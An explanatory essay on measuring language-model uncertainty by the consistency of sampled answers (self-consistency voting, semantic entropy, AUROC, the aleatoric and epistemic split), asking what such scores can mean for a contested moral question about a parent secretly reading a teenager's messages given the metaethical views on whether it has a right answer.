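# Measuring a language model's uncertainty about moral questions by the consistency of its answers

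## How repeated answers measure uncertainty about facts

Consistency-based uncertainty estimation is a family of methods for judging how far to trust a language model's answer. The user asks the model the same question many times and measures how much the answers differ. The uncertainty score is low if all twenty answers name Paris as the capital of France, but high if twenty answers give six different dates for the same battle.

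Researchers built and tested these methods on questions with known answers, drawn from trivia, school arithmetic and biomedicine. Anyone can also apply them to a moral question, such as whether a parent who fears self-harm may secretly read a teenager's messages. A model can answer that question fifty times, and the methods will produce a number for how much the answers agree. What that number could mean depends on what the methods do at each step and on what the researchers tested.

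### Drawing several answers from one model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, use as the basic measure of a model's confidence in that answer:

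p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

Here x is the question, s is the answer, and s₁, s₂ and so on are its tokens. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the answer is nearly the same each time. Sampling picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a token with probability 0.1 is chosen about one time in ten. A setting called temperature makes less likely tokens more or less frequent. Each answer generated by sampling is called a sample. Many samples for the same prompt show roughly how the model's probability is spread over the possible answers, and the methods below all start from such a set of samples.

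### Voting on the final answer

The simplest way to use repeated answers is to take a vote. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google, 2022) introduced self-consistency voting to get more correct answers from models on arithmetic and reasoning problems. The method builds on chain-of-thought prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model writes out its working before it answers. At the time, researchers usually generated one answer by greedy decoding and accepted it.

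Wang and colleagues sampled 40 outputs per question, took the final answer from each (for arithmetic, the first number after the words "The answer is"), and returned the most common one. In one of their examples, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

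The method assumes that correct reasoning tends to lead to the same answer even when the steps differ, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. In 2022, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. Weighting each vote by the probability of its output, adjusted for length, gave almost the same result as a plain count (74.1% on GSM8K).

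Wang and colleagues also found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer rose and fell with accuracy on GSM8K, and they proposed using that share to estimate how unsure the model was. They noted that the vote requires final answers from a fixed set, because it must be possible to tell when two answers match, which is easy with numbers. They thought the vote might also work for free text, given a good test of whether two answers agree.

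Combining repeated answers seems to improve accuracy less on recent models, and their wrong answers seem more likely to agree. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (Loo, 2025), a small study of two Gemini 2.5 models that already answered most of the questions correctly, found improvements of 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points from combining up to 20 samples. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared models with their reasoning mode on and off, over 74,944 samples. With reasoning on, two independently drawn wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. Because matching wrong answers look the same as matching correct ones, a unanimous set of samples is weaker evidence of correctness than it was for the models of 2022.

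### Measuring the spread: semantic entropy

The agreement share looks only at the winner. Entropy, a measure of spread from information theory, takes in the losing answers as well. If the answers fall into groups with shares p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where Σ means that the terms for all the groups are added up. The unit is the bit. When every answer falls in one group, H is 0. Two equal groups give 1 bit and four equal groups give 2. To see what entropy adds to a vote, suppose the most frequent answer has a share of 0.6. If a single rival holds the other 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the other 0.4 is scattered evenly over twenty rivals, the entropy is 2.7 bits, although the vote comes out the same.

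Applied directly to text, the formula wrongly treats every change of wording as a change of answer. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed grouping the answers by meaning first and then computing the entropy over the groups, which they called semantic entropy. Their example uses three answers to the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Grouping | Group | Share p | −p log₂ p |
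|---|---|---|---|
| By wording | "Paris" | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| | "It's Paris" | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| | "London" | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| | **Entropy** | | **1.36 bits** |
| By meaning | "Paris" and "It's Paris" | 0.9 | 0.14 |
| | "London" | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| | **Entropy** | | **0.47 bits** |

(Kuhn and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they report these values as 0.94 and 0.33.) The model is the same in both halves of the table. Two thirds of its apparent uncertainty was about phrasing, and it disappears when we count answers with the same meaning as one answer.

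The full procedure has three steps. The first is to sample several answers to the same question. The second is to group them by two-way entailment, so that two answers belong together if each implies the other. To do this, Kuhn and colleagues used a smaller language model, DeBERTa-large, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it the question along with each answer, because an answer like "Paris" implies nothing on its own. They checked its judgements against 300 answers they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on the other.

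Two answers are grouped together only if each entails the other, because a precise answer usually implies a vague one but not the reverse. This rule can separate answers that agree for most purposes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a later version of the method. Asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The grouping step put these in separate groups, and the entropy came out high.

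The third step is to compute H over the groups, and there are two ways to obtain the shares. The first adds up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. Before adding, Farquhar and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each answer, because a long answer would otherwise get a low probability merely for being long. This version needs the model's token probabilities, which the providers of commercial models often withhold.

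The other version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses only counts. A group's share is the number of samples in it divided by the total number of samples. If six of ten samples read "Paris", three read "It's Paris" and one reads "London", the shares are 0.9 and 0.1 and the entropy is again 0.47 bits. This version needs only the text of the answers, and it approaches the probability version as the number of samples grows, but it is coarse when there are few samples. With ten samples, the smallest possible disagreement is a nine-to-one split, so no score between 0 and 0.47 bits is possible.

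### Checking the score against known answers

An uncertainty score of this kind earns its name only if it tends to be higher when the model is wrong. Checking that requires ground truth, meaning an accepted right answer to each question against which somebody can mark the model's answer. The standard measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For present purposes it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and a coin toss has 0.5. (The sentence in Kuhn and colleagues' paper that defines it has the right and wrong answers swapped, evidently by a slip.)

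To see how AUROC is calculated, suppose a model answers five questions. Its two wrong answers have entropies of 0.97 and 0.47 bits, and its three right answers have entropies of 0, 0.47 and 0.72 bits. Pairing each wrong answer with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong answer at 0.97 has higher entropy than all three right answers, which counts as 3. The wrong answer at 0.47 is higher than one, tied with one and lower than one, which counts as 1.5 because a tie counts as half. The AUROC is 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75.

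Kuhn and colleagues ran this test with OPT, a family of openly available models, on about 8,000 questions from each of two datasets: TriviaQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, and CoQA, which contains questions about a passage given to the model. With the largest model, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Simply counting the groups reached 0.79 on TriviaQA. Ten samples fell into 3.9 groups on average when the model's answer was wrong and 1.9 when it was right.

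Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five datasets, 30 combinations in all. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and elementary mathematics. For each question, they sampled ten answers at temperature 1 to compute the entropy, and one at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt. GPT-4 compared that attempt with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong. The researchers withheld the source passages included in some of the datasets because the models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

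Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning, 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states. The counting version did about as well as the version that uses probabilities. In a separate test, Farquhar and colleagues applied the counting version to 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4, 45 of them false, and it beat the alternatives they tried. These were substantial improvements for 2024, but an AUROC of 0.79 means that in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer gets an uncertainty score at least as high as the wrong one.

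Some of those failures follow from the design, because Farquhar and colleagues aimed to detect only errors they call confabulations, which are both wrong and arbitrary in that a different random draw would have produced a different answer. In their example, a model is asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, and under identical instructions it names the correct variant in some samples and a neighbouring variant in others. By contrast, a model that has absorbed a common misconception repeats it in every sample, so all ten answers fall in one group and the entropy is zero. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not address such systematic errors, whether they come from false training data, faulty reasoning or training that rewards misleading the user. Their test set contained these errors anyway, so they treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the score detects confabulations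 alone.

Later work found the blind spot in practice. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested semantic entropy on four newer small models and obtained AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.88 on TriviaQA. For one of them, Qwen3 4B, a large fraction of the questions had near-zero entropy, and the model got some of those questions wrong. Results also vary with the type of question. Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested three meaning-based scores on the GPT-4.1 family and Llama 4 Maverick. The best score on each dataset had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.79. The lowest came from a multiple-choice science test, whose format resembles a forced choice among moral verdicts. Mbacke and colleagues insist that users evaluate any such score on their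 own labelled data before relying on it.

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks answers. A score can rank them well and still be useless as a probability, so Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, test calibration separately. If a calibrated method assigns a confidence of 0.8 to a batch of answers, about 80% of them are correct. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared four methods on science and mathematics questions, using 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Only the share of samples that reached the same final answer was well calibrated. The models' stated confidence and two methods based on token probabilities were not. This is good recent evidence that agreement tracks correctness on questions whose answers can be marked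 right or wrong.

### The same steps on a moral question

These methods need little adjustment for the parent's question. An answer normally contains a verdict (permissible, wrong or undecided) and some reasons for it, much as an answer in Wang and colleagues' experiments contained a final number and the working. One can count the verdicts and ignore the reasons. Suppose the verdict on the secret reading is "permissible" in seven of ten samples, "wrong" in two and "undecided" in one. The vote then returns "permissible" with an agreement share of 0.7. The entropy over the shares 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 is 1.16 bits, which can be called verdict entropy because the groups are moral verdicts.

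So far the calculation is the same as for the capital of France. Farquhar and colleagues next marked each answer right or wrong against a reference answer, but the case of the parent and the teenager has no accepted reference answer.

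## What the methods lose when no answer is known to be right

The reference answers in the factual tests let researchers grade a model's work, and they are also the reason disagreement among samples is related to error. A model that gives four different answers to a question with exactly one right answer must be wrong in some of its samples. But if the question may have several right answers, a model could give the same four answers whether it knows the subject well or knows nothing about it, and the entropy would be identical.

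How useful the methods remain for the parent's question therefore depends on why it has no reference answer. There may be a right answer that nobody can certify, several right answers, or no fact that makes any answer right. Philosophers have defended all three positions, and an entropy score means something different under each.

### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Moral realists hold that moral claims report facts and that some of them are true. On this view, the parent's secret reading is either wrong or not wrong, whatever anyone thinks about it. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares moral agreement to agreement about a bomb: agreeing that an action is right does not make it right, just as agreeing that a bomb is safe does not make it safe. Careful and honest thought does not guarantee the right answer either. A realist can therefore accept that nobody has an answer key for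 contested cases and still believe that one exists in principle.

Realists also have explanations for why people still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists self-interest, prejudice, lack of imagination and disputes about non-moral facts. For example, two people might share every moral principle relevant to the parent's case and disagree only about whether secret monitoring prevents self-harm. In *How is moral disagreement a problem for realism*, Enoch dismisses some arguments from disagreement and treats others as challenges to realism, not refutations.

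Even if moral realism is true, someone still has to decide which answers to label correct. Sarah McGrath argues that you don't know something if another person denies it and you have no more reason to think they are mistaken than that you are. She applies this to hotly contested issues such as capital punishment and eating meat. If she is right, an annotator who labels such a case "wrong" does not know that the label is correct, even when it is. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, say that ground-truth data for morality is hard to build because there are many moral frameworks and bias is widespread. They used an algorithm to label moral judgements without human supervision, but still measured its success on existing benchmarks.

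A realist can also hold that some moral questions have no single correct answer. David Brink and Russ Shafer-Landau, among others, have explored this idea, which attributes the lack of a single answer either to vagueness or to incommensurable values, meaning values that share no common scale. A teenager's privacy and safety might be two such values. "Permissible" and "wrong" could then both be acceptable verdicts on the parent, and no further discovery would decide between them. Critics reply that the vague questions are mostly not the ones people argue about most fiercely. Competent inquirers would presumably stop holding confident views about a question once they noticed that it had no determinate answer.

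Some relativists also allow several correct answers. In what they call faultless disagreement, two people contradict each other about the same claim, and each is right by their own standards.

These views differ from permissivism, the view that the same evidence can license different beliefs. A permissivist may think that two careful people can reasonably reach opposite verdicts about the parent even though only one verdict is correct. The difference matters because the mathematics depends on how many answers are correct, not on how many a sensible person could hold.

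Finally, there may be no moral facts. Non-cognitivists think people who make moral judgements are not trying to state truths. A.J. Ayer held that someone who calls stealing wrong is expressing disapproval and says nothing true or false. Error theorists regard moral claims roughly as an atheist regards claims about God. They think people who make moral claims are trying to say something true but never succeed, because nothing in the world would make those claims true.

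Some anti-realists accept moral facts and deny only that they are objective, so rejecting realism does not by itself lead to this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates the difference with a diamond, which is carbon whatever anyone believes but is worth $1,000 only because of what people think it is worth. If moral facts are like the diamond's price, a person can still be wrong about them, just as someone can misquote a price.

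In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism, according to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*. About 21% leaned towards non-cognitivism and, on another question that fewer people answered, about 5% towards error theory. Most respondents, then, would not conclude that a moral question has no right answer just because there is no answer key.

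### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Researchers have terms for part of this distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what a model does not know or has learned wrongly, and better training can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the data. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question with several equally valid responses. A model that gives six dates for a battle because it never learned the date has epistemic uncertainty. If a user asks for one planet with rings, a model may answer "Saturn" in some samples and "Uranus" in others even though it knows the subject well.

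Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic (due to lack of knowledge) or aleatoric (due to chance) depends on how one describes the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Most people treat the outcome as pure chance, but somebody who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict it better than chance, and for that person the uncertainty is epistemic. Researchers also disagree about how to define epistemic uncertainty. In a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a case in which only two hypotheses remain, each predicting a different answer with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to zero if it means the number of hypotheses left.

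The same thing happens in the case of the parent and the teenager. A realist who believes in one right verdict will call a model's divided answers epistemic uncertainty, while someone who believes that privacy and safety are incommensurable will call at least part of the division aleatoric. They can disagree about this even when they agree on the counts from the same fifty samples.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, make the distinction precise enough to prove things about it. They write p* for the true distribution of answers to a question and p for the model's distribution, both over groups of answers with the same meaning. For the capital of France, p* gives Paris a probability of 1. If a question has two equally correct answers, p* gives each of them 0.5. The model's total uncertainty is then

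total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the true distribution, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p*‖p) = Σ p* log₂ (p* / p)

It is zero when the model's distribution matches the true one and grows as they move apart. Tomov and colleagues treat it as the epistemic uncertainty, or in plainer terms the model's error. (They use natural logarithms. The figures here are in bits.)

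Suppose a model chooses between two verdicts and gives the first in 90% of its samples and the second in 10%, so that p = (0.9, 0.1). Its entropy is 0.47 bits. The error depends entirely on p*:

| True distribution p* | Aleatoric part, H(p*) | Error, KL(p*‖p) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0): only the first verdict is right | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| (0.9, 0.1): the same split as the model's | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |
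| (0.5, 0.5): both equally right | 1 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| (0, 1): only the second verdict is right | 0 | 3.32 | 3.32 |

The model behaves identically in all four rows. Someone who sees only its samples cannot tell which row applies.

### What one right answer guarantees

If exactly one answer is right, only the first and last rows of the table are possible. H(p*) is zero, and the error simplifies to −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the right answer. Tomov and colleagues prove two results for this case, which together explain why semantic entropy did well on trivia.

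They prove in Theorem 3.1 that high entropy guarantees error. When entropy is high, no answer can have a very large share of the samples, so the right answer can't either, whichever it is. If α is the largest share that any answer could have at that level of entropy, the error is at least −log₂ α.

The earlier split on the parent's question (0.7 "permissible", 0.2 "wrong", 0.1 "undecided") has an entropy of 1.16 bits. With three possible verdicts, no verdict can have a share above about 0.71 at that entropy, so the error must be at least 0.49 bits. The actual error is 0.51 bits if "permissible" is right, 2.32 if "wrong" is right and 3.32 if "undecided" is right. All three exceed the minimum, which can be calculated without knowing the right verdict.

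Low entropy gives no such guarantee, because a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one, and the error is then large, as in the last row of the table. Theorem 3.2 therefore gives only a probability, and it brings in the model's record on other questions. Let δ be the threshold below which entropy counts as low, and let γ be the smallest share that the top answer can have below that threshold. Let L be the model's average error over all the questions. Then

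Pr(error ≤ −log₂ γ, given entropy ≤ δ) ≥ 1 − L / [−log₂(1 − γ) × Pr(entropy ≤ δ)]

The reasoning behind the formula is that each confident mistake adds a large amount to the average error, so a model with a small average error cannot have made many of them.

If a model splits its samples 0.9 to 0.1 on every question, each question has an entropy of 0.47 bits. We can take this as the threshold, so γ is 0.9 and −log₂(1 − γ) is 3.32. If the model's favoured answer is right on 95% of questions, the average error is 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 3.32, or 0.31 bits, and the formula guarantees a small error on at least 91% of questions. If the favoured answer is right on only 60%, the average error rises to 1.42 bits and the guarantee falls to 57%. The entropy is the same in both cases, so low entropy is reassuring only if we already know that the model is usually right.

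### What happens without that restriction

Both theorems depend on p* having all its weight on one answer. Proposition 3.3 covers any p*, and its proof takes two lines. For any distribution p that a model might produce, the error is zero if p* equals p, but it is at least log₂ K bits if p* puts all its weight on the model's least frequent answer, where K is the number of possible answers. With two verdicts, the error in the second case is at least 1 bit, and for p = (0.9, 0.1) it is 3.32 bits.

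The proposition applies to every score calculated from p, including entropy, the agreement share and the number of groups. Taking more samples gives a better estimate of p, but even knowing p exactly would not separate error from legitimate variety.

Tomov and colleagues add that the trouble comes from not knowing how many answers are correct. If we knew in advance that two verdicts were equally correct, entropy would be informative again, but low entropy would be the warning sign. A model that divided its samples evenly between the two verdicts would have no error, while one that split them 0.9 to 0.1 would have an error of 0.74 bits.

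### The test on questions with several correct answers

To see how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions for which they could estimate p*. They took questions with several accepted answers from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and used GPT-4.1 mini to reword each question to ask for just one answer. For example, "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and one of the accepted answers, and used another model, Gemma 3 12B, to check whether each passage actually stated the fact.

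Each answer's probability in p* is its share of the passages. For the fire triangle, there were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, there were 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions.

The argument for counting passages is that models learn facts from text, and a model with unlimited data would reproduce the frequencies in its training text. Wikipedia is used as a substitute because developers do not publish their training text. Counts from two other large collections gave similar distributions. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as their training data grows.

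They tested six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with 30 samples per question for semantic entropy. Because error is now a quantity rather than right or wrong, they replaced the AUROC with the closely related concordance, the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also has the larger error. Chance is still 0.5.

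| Questions | Correct answers | Concordance of semantic entropy, lowest to highest of six models |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | One | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| AmbigQA* | Often several | 0.57 to 0.67 |
| MAQA* | Several | 0.52 to 0.59 |

Other methods did little better. Combining three different models gave 0.50 or 0.51 on MAQA*, and classifiers that use the models' internal states reached 0.65 at most. Performance fell as H(p*) rose, and on the questions with the most evenly spread correct answers, many uncertainty scores tended to be higher when the error was smaller.

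Between the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, concordance improved from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but worsened from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that small models often have not learned any of the correct answers, so their answers vary and their entropy still reflects that lack of knowledge. In the instruction-tuned models, entropy fell to zero on most questions, even when several answers were correct.

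The measure of error is open to objection. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct, so a model that always answers "oxygen" never says anything false. Its Kullback–Leibler error is still large because it never mentions the other two, though for many purposes a user would not care. The near-chance results show that entropy fails to detect a mismatch with p*, but matching p* is a stricter requirement than avoiding false answers.

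*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) uses the more lenient standard, marking an answer right if it matches any accepted answer. It measures how well a predictor identifies the answers to reject, on a scale where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is the best possible. For Qwen3 14B, a predictor based on semantic entropy scored 0.64 on TriviaQA, 0.42 on AmbigQA and 0.09 on NCQA, a small set of yes-or-no questions from fact-checking sources. The decline therefore appears under this standard too, although it is milder on AmbigQA.

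Of these datasets, NCQA has the questions most like contested moral ones. One is whether the Middle Ages were the Dark Ages, and both yes and no are accepted answers. All five models in the study scored 100% on the items with conflicting evidence, because either answer counted as correct. Such items therefore contain no errors for an uncertainty score to detect, no matter how a model's sampled answers split.

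Entropy did not fail in every study. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite work by Yang and colleagues (2025) in which entropy and consistency remained good estimators on questions with several answers. Tomov and colleagues point out that the models in that work had to list all the valid answers at once, which is a different task from choosing one.

### Why morality has no equivalent of the Wikipedia counts

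One could repeat the procedure for the parent's question by counting the passages that call such secret reading wrong and those that call it permissible. The result would be a distribution, but there is little reason to call it p*. MAQA and AmbigQA already supplied a list of correct answers, and the Wikipedia counts only weighted them. For a contested moral question, the list itself is in dispute, so a count of passages would give weight to a false verdict if many people had written it down.

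Surveys have the same limitation. In the PhilPeople results, 63% of philosophers would switch the trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five, 13% would not, and 25% gave another response. One can substitute these shares for p* and calculate how far a model's answers are from them. A small distance would show that the model divides its verdicts much as those philosophers do. Another population could give different shares, which would change the model's "error" without any change in the model.

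In a related approach to moral values in text, *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) treats disagreement among human annotators as aleatoric uncertainty and models it statistically, using more than 250,000 annotations. This is a sensible way to study how people label texts, but the distribution of labels can be treated as the moral truth only if one holds that moral facts consist in what that population thinks. Dancy's remark about the bomb is an objection to treating it that way.

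### Applying the theorems to the parent's question

If one verdict is right but nobody can certify it, Theorem 3.1 still holds, because it doesn't depend on knowing which answer is right. When the model's answers split 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the error is at least 0.49 bits or, more simply, at least 30% of the samples are wrong. This bound on the model's reliability doesn't require settling any moral question.

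When samples disagree, the majority verdict may still be right. Treating disagreement as a sign of error also assumes that all the samples answer the same question. If a prompt leaves out a teenager's age, one sample may be right about a thirteen-year-old and another about a nineteen-year-old.

Theorem 3.2 is much less useful for contested moral questions. Its formula still holds, but it includes the model's average error, which nobody can calculate without knowing the right answers. One could measure that error on claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that parents have a responsibility to look after their children. But a model could do very well on those claims and badly on disputed ones, so applying the result to disputed cases would require a further assumption. Someone who thinks the model is right about 95% of contested cases will draw a different conclusion from the same unanimous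 verdict than someone who thinks it is right about 60%, and the samples give neither of them a reason to change their mind.

A permissivist is in the same position as the realist. Two verdicts may both be reasonable, but if only one is true, p* still has all its weight on the true verdict.

If several verdicts are correct, neither theorem applies. High entropy may mean that the model has learned both acceptable verdicts, and low entropy may mean that it has learned only one. Moral questions may also lack a weight for each correct answer. The fire-triangle counts provided these weights for a factual question, but incommensurable values do not. If privacy and safety share no common scale, there may be no sense in which "permissible" is 60% of the right answer and "wrong" is 40%. In that case the distribution p* does not exist, and the formula for error cannot be applied.

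Relativism is easier to handle, because once someone fixes the standards for judging the parent, at most one of two contradictory verdicts is true by those standards. If one is true, Theorem 3.1 applies again, and the error it guarantees is relative to those standards. But verdicts could also vary without error if different samples applied different standards.

If, as error theory holds, every moral verdict is untrue, the marker records every sample as a mistake, whatever the entropy. The AUROC compares wrong answers with right ones, so it cannot be calculated when there are no right ones.

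Many non-cognitivists want to keep the idea of a moral mistake, though they might seem to have no use for it. Bex-Priestley (2018) discusses the best-known attempt, by Simon Blackburn, in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*. On Blackburn's account, when I wonder whether my moral opinion is mistaken, I am wondering whether it would survive if I became better informed, more sensitive, more imaginative or more coherent. Egan objects in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error* that this makes me immune to one kind of mistake. An opinion of mine that would survive every improvement could not be wrong, although I can think that other people's most settled opinions are wrong. Bex-Priestley accepts that expressivists, as present-day non-cognitivists of this kind are known, cannot coherently suspect themselves of such a mistake, but he does not think this is a defect.

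This account makes the word "error" meaningful again, but it does not identify which answers are errors. To judge whether the verdict on the parent is right, we would have to know what a person would think after all the improvements. Bex-Priestley also allows that different people's improvements might lead them to different settled views, so there might be more than one answer to check the verdict against.

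On Ayer's simpler version of non-cognitivism, no moral verdict is true or false. There is then no p*, so the Kullback–Leibler term has no value and it makes no sense to ask whether the model is wrong. The entropy of 1.16 bits still correctly describes how the model responds to that prompt at that setting. If the sampled shares are accurate, the next answer has a 70% chance of being "permissible", and anyone can check that prediction.

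## Fixing the question and the form of the answer

Verdict entropy describes a model's response to one exact prompt. Before we can use it to learn about the parent's dilemma, we have to decide which facts to state, how to word the question and which answers to allow. Each of these choices can change the entropy a lot even if the model stays the same.

### Facts the question leaves out

The question about the parent does not give the teenager's age or the reason for the fear of self-harm. A careful adviser would ask about both, but a language model may assume these details instead. The verdicts can disagree because the assumptions vary between samples, and the model can seem more certain than it is if it makes the same assumption every time. For example, if it always assumes a thirteen-year-old who has written about self-harm, the verdicts will probably agree, but the low entropy won't measure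 the model's uncertainty about a case with a seventeen-year-old and only a vague worry.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with factual questions. They built 539 sets of three related questions from MAQA, the dataset of questions with several correct answers. One question in each set has a single right answer, one accepts any of several answers, and one is ambiguous because it lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, one set includes a question about the first football club to win three named European cups, and the ambiguous version replaces the names with "all three of those tournaments". GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked them and rewrote many of the ambiguous ones.

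Five models answered the questions, and the researchers scored 16 uncertainty methods on how well each picked out the answers to reject, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the clear single-answer questions and 0.444 when the ambiguous ones were mixed in, and the other 15 methods also got worse. The models tended to settle on one reading of an ambiguous question and repeat it, so these questions got lower uncertainty scores than clear questions that the models answered wrongly. GPT-4.1 was right on 94.8% of the single-answer questions but did not ask for clarification on any of the 539 ambiguous ones. Llama 3.1 8B asked most often, at 3.5%.

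The prompt probably contributed to those low rates, because it told the models to give only the answer, in one short sentence. The study also left out reasoning models. Its results show that a model can answer consistently when the question is incomplete, but we can't use them to estimate how often a current model would ask for the teenager's age.

### Separating missing facts from remaining disagreement

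One remedy is to write several versions of the question that fill the gaps differently, sample answers to each version and compare them. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, developed this into a method of measurement. In their example, "Who is the president of this country?" needs a clarification such as "This country refers to the US." A language model writes a set of clarifications, and the model under test answers the question with each one attached. The entropy of all the answers together then splits into two parts:

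H(Y | X) = E[H(Y | X, C)] + I(Y; C | X)

X is the original question, C is the clarification and Y is the answer. The first term on the right is the entropy of the answers to each clarified version, averaged over versions. The second term, called mutual information, measures how much the mix of answers differs between versions, and is zero if every version gets the same mix.

Suppose we write four versions of the parent's case and draw ten samples for each:

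| Version of the case | "Permissible" | "Wrong" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 13, has written about self-harm | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Aged 13, parent has only a vague worry | 6 | 4 | 0.97 |
| Aged 17, has written about self-harm | 8 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Aged 17, parent has only a vague worry | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **All 40 answers together** | **24** | **16** | **0.97** |

The average entropy within a version is 0.42 bits, so differences between versions account for the remaining 0.97 − 0.42 = 0.55 bits, more than half of the total. If the model always answered the original question as if it described the first situation, without stating this assumption, all its answers would be "permissible" and the entropy would be zero. Those answers would not show that its verdicts depend on age and evidence, or that they are divided in the two middle cases.

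The split depends on how much weight each version gets. Equal weights are convenient, but a parent who asks this question may be much more likely to be in one situation than another, so the separate rows are worth reporting as well as the totals.

Hou and colleagues interpret the spread between versions as aleatoric uncertainty caused by ambiguity. They treat the average entropy within a version as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty only on the assumption that ambiguity is the sole source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption is hard to accept for a moral question, because a fully stated case may still have two acceptable verdicts if privacy and safety are incommensurable. The 0.42 bits are best described as the disagreement that remains once the prompt includes the facts.

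Hou and colleagues tested whether the spread between versions could identify ambiguous questions. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on 200 questions from AmbigQA, with ten samples at temperature 0.5. The AUROC, the chance that an ambiguous question scores higher than an unambiguous one, was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy on the original questions. It rose to 0.90 when they replaced the generated clarifications with the dataset's own. Much of the method's success therefore depends on good clarifications, which someone studying a single dilemma can write by hand.

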